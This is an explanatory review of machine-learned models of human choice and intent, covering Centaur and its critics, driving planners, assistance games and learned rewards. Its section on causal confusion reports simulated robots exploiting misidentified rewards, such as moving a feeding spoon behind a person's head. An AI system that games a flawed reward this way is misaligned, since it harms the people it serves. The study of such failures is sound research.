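In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested such theories on people's choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They also trained neural networks to look for better theories. The first network could learn only the curve u and kept the rest of expected utility theory, with the Boltzmann formula turning values into choice probabilities. Later networks had fewer restrictions, and the last had none. It used all the payoffs and probabilities in both gambles to predict how often people would choose each one.

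| Model | What it can learn | Problems where it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | How people value payoffs | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | Also how people weigh probabilities | 82.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Anything, including effects of one gamble on the other | 84.8% |
| Mixture of theories | Which of a few curves people use for each pair | 84.2% |

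The learned curves resembled the ones theorists had proposed, but predicted choices better than any of them. None of 21 other well-known theories did better than prospect theory.

Expected utility theory and prospect theory both give the $40 the same value whether the alternative is a coin toss for $100 or a small chance of $1,000. The unrestricted network could let the value of one gamble depend on the other, which improved predictions more than any other step in the series. Some existing theories also allow for such effects but captured them less well. To see which effects mattered, Peterson and colleagues let the curves vary with different pieces of information. Predictions improved only slightly when the utility of a payoff could depend on the other payoffs in the same gamble, but much more when it could also depend on the payoffs in the other gamble.

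The researchers then expressed this discovery as a readable theory, the "mixture of theories" in the table. It has two probability curves and two utility curves, one that weighs gains and losses equally and one that weighs losses more heavily. A network takes both gambles as input and sets how the curves are blended. This model predicted choices about as well as the unrestricted network and needed less data.

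The unrestricted network beat the learned version of prospect theory by only 2.5 percentage points. The experts' theories predicted choices better than the networks did when the datasets were the size psychologists usually collect. Peterson and colleagues suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple, since nobody could have detected more complicated patterns in them.

### One model for 160 experiments

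Prospect theory doesn't cover how people learn, explore or plan. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) aimed to build a single model that could predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. They assembled Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments, with 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people, most of them from rich Western societies. Each transcript gives the instructions, followed by everything that one participant saw, chose and was told. To create their model, Centaur, the researchers trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to predict the choices. They kept the original parameters fixed and trained a set of added ones equal to 0.15% of the total.

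They trained it on 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest, using this score:

score = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the choice the person made)

Centaur scored 0.44 (lower is better), compared with 0.58 for Llama before the extra training and 0.56 for a set of 14 models, mostly from the psychological literature, each applied to the tasks it suited. Centaur's score is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the expert models. Centaur beat the expert models in all but one experiment.

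However, this comparison favoured Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each expert model a single set of parameters for all participants, because they wanted to predict the choices of people the model had not seen. Psychologists usually fit these parameters to each person separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Centaur bases its predictions on everything a participant has done so far, so it can adjust to someone unusually cautious. Part of its lead may therefore come from adjusting to individuals rather than from having a better account of people in general.

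### The task or the pattern of past choices

The same access to past choices led to the most serious criticism of Centaur. Many people often repeat their last choice or alternate, and a model can use these habits to predict choices without representing what the person is doing. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task description and found that Centaur still predicted choices better than the expert models. When they removed past choices instead, Centaur did worse than those models on some tasks.

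*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reports similar tests on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the expert models on two of the four when given only a list of past choices, and on all four when the researchers replaced the instructions with an order to always press J. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions. The second result is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed a participant who often pressed other keys, and a human reader predicting that person's next choice would also have ignored the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it was using some of what the researchers removed.

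The fullest test so far comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, then removed parts of the text step by step in 27 experiments, using eight of the models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing survived:

share kept = (ln k − score with parts removed) / (ln k − score with the full text)

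Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the score for guessing at random, which is 0.69 with two options. A model that scores 0.49 with the full text and 0.59 with part of it missing has kept half of its advantage over guessing.

| Text the models received | Share kept |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| What participants saw and were told replaced by vague words, such as "a shape" or "some points" | −12% |
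| Past choices only | −26% |

Masking what participants saw and were told accounted for 75.7% of the total loss, removing the instructions for 12.5%, and removing the sentences around the choices for 11.7%. Oh and Gobet conclude that past choices alone do not explain the models' success. Xie and Zhu's finding held on the two sequential tasks they had examined, but not on average across the 27 tasks.

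A negative share means the models did worse than guessing, probably because the masked text was so unlike their training data that they made confident mistakes. The test therefore shows what these models rely on, but not how well past choices could predict behaviour. Measuring that would require training a model on past choices alone.

Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where participants picked the odd one out of three objects and the trials were unrelated. It did change the predictions in an experiment where participants chose between smaller payments now and larger ones later, and each offer depended on the previous answer. The models had apparently learned when order matters, which copying recent choices would not explain.

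### Predicting one choice and producing many

A model can predict a person's next choice well and still behave quite unlike a person when it makes all the choices itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out more often for the first 50 rounds, and a second machine pays out more often after that. Someone plays the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for another 45. A rule that predicts they will repeat their last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the rule generates every choice after the first by repeating its own last one, it never switches to the second machine.

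Namazova and colleagues found something similar with Centaur. It predicted choices in such a game better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama adapted more normally. The choices in this test came from a simulated learner, so the test does not directly compare Centaur with people.

Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on a task for which they had human data, in which participants have either one or six free choices between two slot machines. People with six choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur earned about as many points as people did on this task (54.1 on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. When Namazova and colleagues looked at the choices round by round, they found that Centaur reproduced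 neither the effect of having more choices left nor people's improvement over the rounds, even though its average score was similar.

This weakness matters for machines that plan ahead. A robot deciding whether to hand someone a tool needs to predict only that person's next move, but planning the next few minutes requires predicting a sequence of moves, each based on earlier predictions, so the robot needs a model that behaves like a person when it runs on its own.

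Bowers (2025) tested Centaur further from its training data. People can usually repeat only about seven digits from memory, and Centaur had predicted their performance on this task better than an expert model. But when Bowers made the lists longer, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. It seems to have learned how people perform on the lists it saw, whereas a model with a memory limit written in by an expert makes sensible predictions for lists of any length. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and that it would not explain human behaviour even if it reproduced it.

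### Familiar experiments and new ones

Oh and Gobet's main result concerns how well learned models carry over to new experiments, but they also tested new participants in familiar experiments. There, model size barely mattered across a range from 135 million to 14 billion parameters. The eight models they could compare most fairly scored between 0.509 and 0.537, and their own copy of Centaur, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.524. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match that copy when given more trainable parameters. They averaged scores over tasks rather than choices, so these figures are not comparable with Centaur's original 0.44. Training on human choices improved scores about ten times as much as making the model larger. Adding participants also helped, but each doubling of the data brought a smaller gain.

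On 18 experiments absent from the training data, the same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training, which scored 0.869, whereas all fourteen had beaten it on familiar experiments. The comparison is demanding, because that model was one of the two or three largest in the study, but it suggests that much of what the models learned from Psych-101 was specific to its experiments.

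Nobody has published expert models for the new experiments, so we can't tell whether expert theories would have done better on them. The few direct comparisons on new tasks have conflicting results, and each put one of the models at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a game with three options after training it on a version with two. Centaur scored 0.42 (lower is better) and the expert model 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 for random guessing. But the expert model had to use parameters from the two-option game, which a psychologist would normally have adjusted. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. The expert model predicted choices better and behaved more like people, but the researchers had fitted it to data from that test.

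What a model learns from simple experiments sometimes transfers to complicated ones. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) used Centaur to predict how programmers would answer questions about code in nine earlier studies. Centaur's predictions were closer to the real answers than Llama's. It also relied less than Llama on participants' earlier answers and gained more from information about the task, which counts against the idea that it only exploits habits.

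General-purpose language models have improved since Centaur came out, and some may no longer need special training to predict people well. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games, personality questionnaires and related tasks. The general-purpose models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 stood out on the leaderboards. Models trained on human behaviour often did worse at predicting individuals, but they were better at preserving the variety in people's answers, which general-purpose models understated.

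### Using a learned model to improve a theory

No model can predict choices perfectly, because people facing the same options choose differently, and the same person may choose differently on different days. The best achievable score is called the *noise ceiling*. Suppose 70% of people take the $40, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 30%. The best possible model predicts a 70% chance for everyone and scores 0.61. A theory that scores 0.63 is then almost as good as possible, even though its score is well above zero.

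Researchers rarely know the best possible score, but a well-trained network gives an estimate of it. If the network scores 0.61 and the theory scores 0.68, where lower is better, the theory is missing a pattern in people's choices. The network may be missing patterns too, so the best possible score could be even lower. Oh and Gobet recommend their models for this purpose, but only for the kinds of experiment the models were trained on.

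Scientific regret minimisation, which compares the two models choice by choice, can also show where the theory fails. Binz and colleagues used it on an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product as good or bad. The researchers first asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the participants' choices. Its proposed explanation was that people choose the product with more good ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. Written as a formula, this strategy predicted choices better than the three strategies in the original study, but much worse than Centaur.

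The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, people had chosen the product with *fewer* good ratings, because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

value = s × (ratings weighted by reliability) + (1 − s) × (number of good ratings)

The experts' reliability weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Suppose only the most reliable expert likes product A, while the two least reliable like product B. The DeepSeek-R1 rule always favours B, by two ratings to one. If s is 0.8, the new formula favours A, with a value of 1 against 0.7 for B. If s is 0.5, it favours B, with 1.19 against 1 for A.

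On a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, the rule scored 181.7, Centaur, a network of 70 billion parameters, scored 72.5, and the new formula, one readable line of algebra, scored 71.7. Unlike in the main comparison, the researchers fitted the expert-style models to each participant separately. This is only one simple task, but it suggests that some of Centaur's lead would disappear if experts could see what their theories were missing.

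### Having a language model write the theory

A person still had to spot the pattern in that example and write the new formula. GeCCo, introduced by Rmus and colleagues in 2025, automates this work. It gives a language model a description of a task and examples of people's choices, and prompts it to write a theory as a short program with a few adjustable parameters. GeCCo then fits the program to data, gives the language model a report of how well the program predicted choices, and prompts it for a better one. ROTE, the system described earlier that guesses a character's routine, also has a language model write programs, but GeCCo's programs are meant to describe how people in general approach a task. According to Oh and Gobet, GeCCo's models matched or beat both Centaur and the best handmade models.

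A readable program can still be nonsense. For example, it might give each of two options a probability of 90%, which would earn it an excellent score whatever people chose. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) presents a rival system, DisCo, and compares it with GeCCo. GeCCo lets each program calculate its own score, so the comparison included a check that this score matched the program's stated probabilities, and it excluded final models that failed such checks.

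Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, went further and used Centaur in place of human participants. In their system, language models design an experiment to distinguish between two theories, collect Centaur's answers, decide which theory did worse and rewrite it. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with real people. Their average errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic rules, "follow the most reliable cue that separates the options" and "count the cues in favour of each". Beating such simple rules is a modest achievement. It is more impressive that the better new theory came close to the theories the same system had developed using people. Those had errors of 0.018, but the system had developed them on the same ten experiments used for the test.

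Centaur's faults evidently did not prevent the search from working. Jagadish and colleagues argue that a simulator only has to be right about the differences between the competing theories, and that researchers should switch to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments become unfamiliar.

### What a predicted choice says about intent

These comparisons mostly test one part of intent inference, the probability of an action given a goal. A better estimate of that probability helps in inferring intent. For instance, a model that accounts for how often people choose badly in a certain kind of situation will not infer too much from one odd choice.

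But in many of these experiments the researchers told everyone what to aim for, such as earning points, so a model could predict choices well without learning how they would change under a different goal. Inverse planning depends on comparing the choices expected under different goals. A developer could try to make this comparison with Centaur by rewriting the instructions, for example so that the participant wants to lose points, and checking whether the predictions change. The results with missing and misleading instructions suggest that the predictions might not change enough. *BehaviorBench* separates inferring a person's characteristics from predicting their behaviour, but the characteristics it covers are personality scores and ages, not goals.

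An explicit utility curve does not separate what people want from the mistakes they make. A curve that gives losses more weight than gains predicts that someone will turn down a coin toss that would win them $120 or lose them $100, whether they mind losses that much or are making a mistake they would regret over many such bets.

Peterson and colleagues' main discovery makes it harder to infer what people want. If the value of $40 depends on the other options, an assistant managing someone's savings can't assign it a single value. The other options either change what people want or distort their judgement, and the mixture of theories predicts the same choices in both cases.

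## How much data learned models need when a machine acts on their predictions

The comparisons of choice models used decisions that people had already made, which the predictions could not influence, but a machine that works beside people affects what they do. For example, if a self-driving car predicts that the driver behind will make room and pulls out, that driver has to react, and the recordings the model learned from may contain few such moments. Researchers call a difference between the situations in training and those in use *distribution shift*, and here the machine causes it by acting on its predictions.

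Planning can make the problem worse. A planner compares many possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. If the model wrongly predicts a good result for an unusual action, the planner is likely to choose it.

### Why small errors grow

Suppose a model is wrong about one step in 1,000 in familiar situations, and a car uses it to plan ten seconds ahead, at ten steps per second. If each mistake affected only one step, the model would make 0.1 mistakes per plan on average. But each prediction builds on the previous ones. In the worst case, a single mistake leads to a situation unlike the training data, and every later prediction is wrong too. A mistake at the first step then spoils 100 steps, a mistake at the second spoils 99, and so on:

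expected wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1) / 2

Here ε is the error rate in familiar situations and T is the number of steps. The limit is about 5 wrong steps for a plan of 100 steps and about 20 for a plan of 200, so doubling the length of the plan roughly quadruples the limit. Errors grow more slowly if the system can recover from them. A car can also observe the road again every fraction of a second and make new predictions about other drivers. This helps less if the car learned its own steering by imitation, because each steering error moves the real car further from the situations it learned from.

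### Merging in front of a simulated driver

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, measured how much data different models need when a robot acts on their predictions. In the 2020 revision of their study, a robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road, with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. A human driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The robot earns the most reward by merging left in front of the driver, who then slows down to make space. If it waits for the driver to pass, it makes less progress.

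The driver is a program that plans five steps ahead. It minimises a weighted sum of penalties for getting close to the other car, getting close to lane edges, leaving the road, making slow progress and using the controls sharply. It also has access to the robot's plan, which is a strong assumption.

The theory-of-mind model uses the same list of costs and planning method, and estimates the weights with IRL. The alternative is a *black-box* model, a neural network that predicts the driver's response without assuming the driver wants anything. The researchers trained this network on three kinds of data. They also tested model-free learning, in which the robot learns what to do by trial and error, without predicting the driver's response.

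| Method | Data about the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | Recorded responses to another car | Merged in front from the start, and improved with data |
| Neural predictor, fixed data | The same recordings | Did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural predictor, interaction data | Responses to the robot's own driving, collected repeatedly | Did not learn to merge in front |
| Neural predictor, idealised data | Also responses to a robot that already drives optimally | Reached the theory-of-mind model's reward with about ten times as much data |
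| Model-free learning | Responses during trial and error | Earned less than the best methods, even with several orders of magnitude more data |

With 2,000 samples of the driver's behaviour, the theory-of-mind robot consistently merged in front, while the robot with idealised data still usually waited for the driver to pass.

The theory-of-mind model and the neural predictors all started with recordings of the driver alone on the road, and at first they predicted much the same behaviour. Their predictions differed about what the driver would do if the robot changed its plan. The neural predictors had no data on the driver reacting to anything, so they predicted that the driver would carry on regardless, and the robot waited. The theory-of-mind model assumed that the driver wanted to avoid collisions, so it predicted that the driver would slow down if the robot merged.

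Collecting data through interaction did not correct the network's mistake. The network's predictions implied that merging would fail, so the robot never tried it and never collected the data that would have shown that merging works. The idealised data solved this problem, but collecting it required knowing in advance the best way to drive. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might sometimes work instead.

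The theory-of-mind model had a big advantage in this test because its assumptions about the driver were exactly right. The researchers concede that it could have failed as the networks did if it had started with different weights and its data had contained no examples of one car influencing another.

### When the assumptions about the driver are wrong

The researchers then changed the driver in eight ways without updating the theory-of-mind model to match. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead, or swerved away at the slightest sign of a merge. Others disliked having a car in their blind spot, judged distance differently, or had weaker control over speed and steering. One panicked and stopped when another car came close, and another drove aggressively, trying to stay in front of the robot.

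The theory-of-mind model did better at first with all of these drivers. With enough data, the black-box model matched it in most cases but did not outperform it.

The robot chose well partly by luck. Merging in front of the aggressive driver was worthwhile over the whole drive, but not over the short distance the robot planned ahead. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down a lot, which made merging look worthwhile in the short term too, so the robot merged. A more accurate model would have led this planner to a worse decision. In some other cases, the altered driver was slower, which made merging easy.

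The version published in 2019 reached a different conclusion. In its test, the robot came up behind the driver and had to pass. A network trained through interaction needed about 100 times as much data as the theory-of-mind model to do nearly as well with the unaltered driver. But the network outperformed the theory-of-mind model after about 500 samples with the driver who planned one step ahead, and after about 900 with the driver who judged distance differently. With the panicking driver, it learned to change lanes and pass at full speed, while the theory-of-mind robot barely avoided the stopped car.

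The researchers replaced this task because most wrong predictions about the driver still led to the right plan. Whether black-box models eventually outperform the theory-of-mind model therefore seems to depend on the task, though the researchers expect them to in general, given enough of the right data. With little data, the theory-of-mind model did better in both versions of the task.

The theory-of-mind model's advantage in transfer did too. When the researchers trained the models on the original driver and tested them on altered ones without retraining, the theory-of-mind model generally kept more of its performance than the network. An unfamiliar driver put the network in situations its training had not covered, but the theory-of-mind model could still predict what someone avoiding a collision would do.

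Swamy and colleagues warn that they studied only one task and one theory-of-mind model, and that their simulated people may deviate from the model in different ways than real drivers do. Tests on recordings of real traffic avoid some of these limits.

### A simple rule against learned planners

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. In an *open-loop* test, the simulator replays a recording and measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over the next eight seconds. In a *closed-loop* test, the planner controls the car for 15 seconds, so its errors, unlike in the open-loop test, affect the situations it faces later. The simulator scores the drive on safety, progress, comfort and keeping to speed limits.

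One of the written planners was the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule published in 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s* the safe gap. The number a limits acceleration, and δ sets how sharply acceleration falls near the target speed. Suppose δ is 4 and the car is at half its target speed. If the gap is twice the safe gap, the car accelerates at 0.69a. If the gap shrinks to the safe gap, the car starts to brake gently.

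| Planner | Kind | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 83 | 55 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Written | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Written | 42 | 92 |

The planners that best predicted what the human driver would do were the worst at driving the car themselves. In one example, PDM-Open correctly predicted which lane the human would take, but once it controlled the car, small errors built up and the car left the road. The closed-loop scores in the table come from tests in which the other cars also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, which might have favoured the hand-written planners. But the scores were similar when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

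Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed improves on the old rule by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulating each of the 15 resulting plans for four seconds, and picking the best. It predicts the movements of other road users by assuming that they all keep their present speed and direction, which is about the simplest behaviour model possible and ignores intent. Removing these predictions lowered the score only from 92 to 86, so the benchmark tests careful driving more than the ability to read other people's intentions.

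The researchers also built a combined planner, which won the 2023 nuPlan competition against 24 other teams. It scored 84 in the open-loop test and 92 in the closed-loop test. But its learned part adjusted only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which the car's controller didn't use, so the combined planner drove exactly like PDM-Closed. When the learned part could adjust the whole plan, the closed-loop score fell to 58.

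PDM-Closed also had advantages that it would lack on a real road. It scored its plans by rules much like the benchmark's own, and it had detailed maps and perfect information about its surroundings. It could not change lanes, and the researchers did not test it specifically in unfamiliar towns or new kinds of situations.

### What more driving data changes

Learned planners might do better with much more data. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, tested this at Waymo, the driverless taxi company. They used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, over 300 times as much as nuPlan contains. Their networks receive five seconds of road users' movements and jointly predict the next 11 seconds for eight of them, without explicitly representing anyone's goals.

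The researchers trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Prediction error fell steadily as computing power increased. For a given amount of computing power C, the best choices followed these patterns:

model size ∝ C^0.63

number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

The best use of ten times the computing power is to make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same computing power, the best driving model was about one-fiftieth the size of the best language model, so it needed far more data relative to its size. The researchers suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, such as going straight, so training requires a lot of driving data to include enough unusual manoeuvres. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger motion models did better when they had enough data.

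Baniodeh and colleagues then had the networks drive a simulated car along a given route for 30 seconds at a time. Larger networks trained with more computing power failed less often, so the networks that predicted better also drove better. The researchers point out that studies with the opposite result, including that of Dauner and colleagues, compared planners with different designs, whereas they themselves changed only the scale of one design.

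The two results are compatible. Among networks of one design, the better predictor may also drive better, while a hand-written planner that predicts human driving badly drives better than either network. The Waymo study did not include a hand-written planner, so it does not show that learned planners have overtaken hand-written ones. It counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had, and the distance condition favours imitation. The improvement also showed signs of levelling off, perhaps because many training examples overlapped.

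Data on other people's driving can replace some of the demonstrations. Networks trained only on the movements of other road users could still predict the researchers' own car fairly well. Ten miles of observed driving were worth about two to three miles of demonstrated driving. However, the same cars collected all the data, so footage from other sources might be worth less.

Learned planners used on real roads can still rely partly on written rules. Dauner and colleagues note that researchers had already driven real cars with learned planners, while using planners made only of written rules outside simulation remained a significant challenge. One of the systems they cite, DriveIRL, combines a planner based on IRL with a written safety filter. Work on such combinations continues with *Mosaic* (2026), a framework for composing written and learned planners.

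### Learning what goals are possible before watching anyone

Pretraining could reduce the need for data about people by letting a system learn about its surroundings first. Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022), in *Basis for Intentions*, applied this idea to IRL. Their system, BASIS, first practises many tasks in a simulator by ordinary reinforcement learning, which requires no human demonstrations. It learns a set of features φ that can describe the rewards of all these tasks, and a set of weights w for each task. It also learns *successor features* ψ, which predict how much of each feature an agent will collect in future after taking an action:

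reward = φ · w

value of an action = ψ · w

Suppose the features are red, orange and green fruit, and someone's weights are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A route that collects three red fruits and one orange is worth 2.6 to them, while a route that collects one red and four orange is worth 1.6. For a new person, BASIS already has the features and a first estimate of where each action leads. It starts from the average of the weights it learned during practice and adjusts them until the person's actions become probable under the Boltzmann formula, while also refining its estimate of where actions lead. Teaching a robot individual features by hand similarly reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but a person supplies each feature.

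In the fruit-picking test, BASIS was first trained to collect one kind of fruit at a time, then learned from an expert who mostly wanted red fruit and sometimes orange. It did better than three other methods while using less than a third as many demonstrations. The same was true in two driving simulators, where the expert had an unfamiliar combination of preferred speed, lane and distance from the car in front.

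Even so, after 10,000 demonstrations of fruit picking, BASIS earned 15 points less than the expert's 40. The expert, like those in the other tests, was artificial. Pretraining accounted for only part of BASIS's advantage. In the fruit-picking and highway tests, a version with successor features but no pretraining did at least as well as the three rival methods, though it did badly at roundabouts.

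BASIS needs fewer demonstrations because its designers do more work beforehand. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to design practice tasks relevant to what the person will want. If those tasks didn't include fruit, the learned features might not represent a preference for it.

### Helping people build houses

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant with very few recordings of people. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, too many to compare one by one with Bayes' rule. The researchers treat the task as an *assistance game*, in which the person and the machine share a reward but only the person knows what it is.

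Their assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. It then searches through possible sequences of actions, averaging over its uncertainty about the house. The assistant needs a simulated player to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, nine of them with a human assistant, and compared several kinds of simulated player. A lower prediction score means that a model gave the real players' actions a higher probability.

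| Simulated player | Prediction score | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Planner that maximises reward | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Network that imitates people | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The imitating network predicted single actions best but built only about half as much as people did in ten minutes. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the shortfall to small errors that accumulate over a game. Adding a planner that is given the goal fixed most of the problem while keeping the player's actions humanlike.

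The player models based on rationality alone did worst, both at predicting people and as practice partners for the assistant. The model that assumed rational planning did well in Swamy and colleagues' study, but the driver in that study did plan rationally. With real players, 18 recorded games were enough for a model trained to imitate them to predict much better than the rationality-based models. The best practice partner combined habits learned from those games with a written description of the player's goals.

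The researchers then compared this assistant with a pretrained one. They generated 10,000 games with the imitating network, hid the house plans, and trained another network to predict the player's next action. This second network acted only when it was confident in its prediction, like software that autocompletes code. They also fine-tuned a version of it on the human assistant's recorded actions.

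| Assistant | Actions the simulated player needed | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained, then trained on the human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

In a study, 16 participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the further-trained assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. If AssistanceZero built the walls too high and the player removed one or two blocks, it removed the rest of the extra blocks.

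Predicting what someone will do next is therefore not enough to help them, at least in this game. But the result is only weak evidence about large-scale pretraining, because the pretrained assistant learned from games generated by an imperfect imitation of five people, while a language model learns from text written by far more people.

AssistanceZero needed few recordings of people because it trained on a large collection of houses that people had built, in a fast simulator with known rules, and because the researchers had defined its reward as one point for each correct change to the building. An assistant for office work or care at home would have no such simulator, and its actions would be harder to score.

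Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that a language model could simulate the person in future assistance games, and that a second model could judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This could greatly reduce the need to record people. But the simulated person would have to behave realistically throughout a long interaction, which Centaur failed to do when it played the slot machines itself.

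## Can people inspect and correct a learned model of intent?

When AssistanceZero built a wall too high, the player could correct it by removing a block, without seeing the assistant's current estimate of the house. Correcting mistakes afterward is good enough in a game, but someone responsible for a robot that feeds patients would want to find a wrong inference before the robot acts on it, and to fix it without causing a new problem.

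An intent model can be interpretable in three senses. People may be able to read what it has inferred, find out why it inferred that, or change part of it and get the effect they expected. The written model of the walker is interpretable in all three. Anyone can read the probability it assigns to the café, trace that probability to how likely each step is under each goal, and predict how a different prior would change it.

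Written models become harder to follow as they grow. Twenty yes-or-no assumptions can combine in more than a million ways, so someone who understands every line may still be surprised by the result. The landmark program described earlier ranked RED above BED only because one block was uncovered at the start, which nobody could tell from the scores. But a patient reader can trace such a result back through meaningful steps. A neural network's calculations are just as visible, but most of its numbers aren't labeled with what they represent.

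Doering and colleagues point out that a language model can predict where a pedestrian is going, but doesn't give people a belief they can edit and feed back into the prediction. They instead built in editable channels for beliefs and desires. The alternative is to look for something similar inside a network that wasn't designed to have it.

### The spoon behind the head

Inspection is most useful when a learned reward relies on a cue that accompanies what people want in the training data but not elsewhere. Researchers call this reliance *causal confusion*. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss it because the test data usually contain the same correlation.

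Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on someone's arm. A small neural network learned a reward from comparisons between pairs of recordings, with the two-option Boltzmann formula that Bobu and colleagues used for feature traces. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the true one. They gave the network 52,326 comparisons per task, then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

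| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the bad behaviour higher than the good behaviour, so the robots had not simply failed to learn.

In the feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reduce the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth, when it should have learned to reduce the distance between them. Both rules give a score of −10 when the spoon is 10 cm in front of the mouth and 0 when it is at the mouth. When the spoon is 10 cm *behind* the mouth, the distance rule gives −10 but the signed rule gives +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head,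 and sometimes behind it.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Tien and colleagues investigated this with a saliency map, which shows how much the predicted reward changes when each input changes slightly. It showed that the model gave a small reward for speed. In the recordings, fast movement had accompanied success slightly more often than not, and a spinning arm could move far faster than any arm in them.

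Removing the inputs that did not affect the true reward, including speed, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position matters and the network was using it wrongly. Checking only which features the network relied on would have missed this problem. The scratching task still failed with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added a hand-written feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched properly.

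Higher accuracy did not guarantee better behaviour either. When the comparisons contained errors, some networks with 99.5% accuracy on held-out data produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### The same problem in chatbots

Developers use the same method to train reward models for chatbots. A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, then scores new answers as the chatbot is trained to produce higher-scoring ones. It is a learned model of what users want, and it too can rely on incidental cues.

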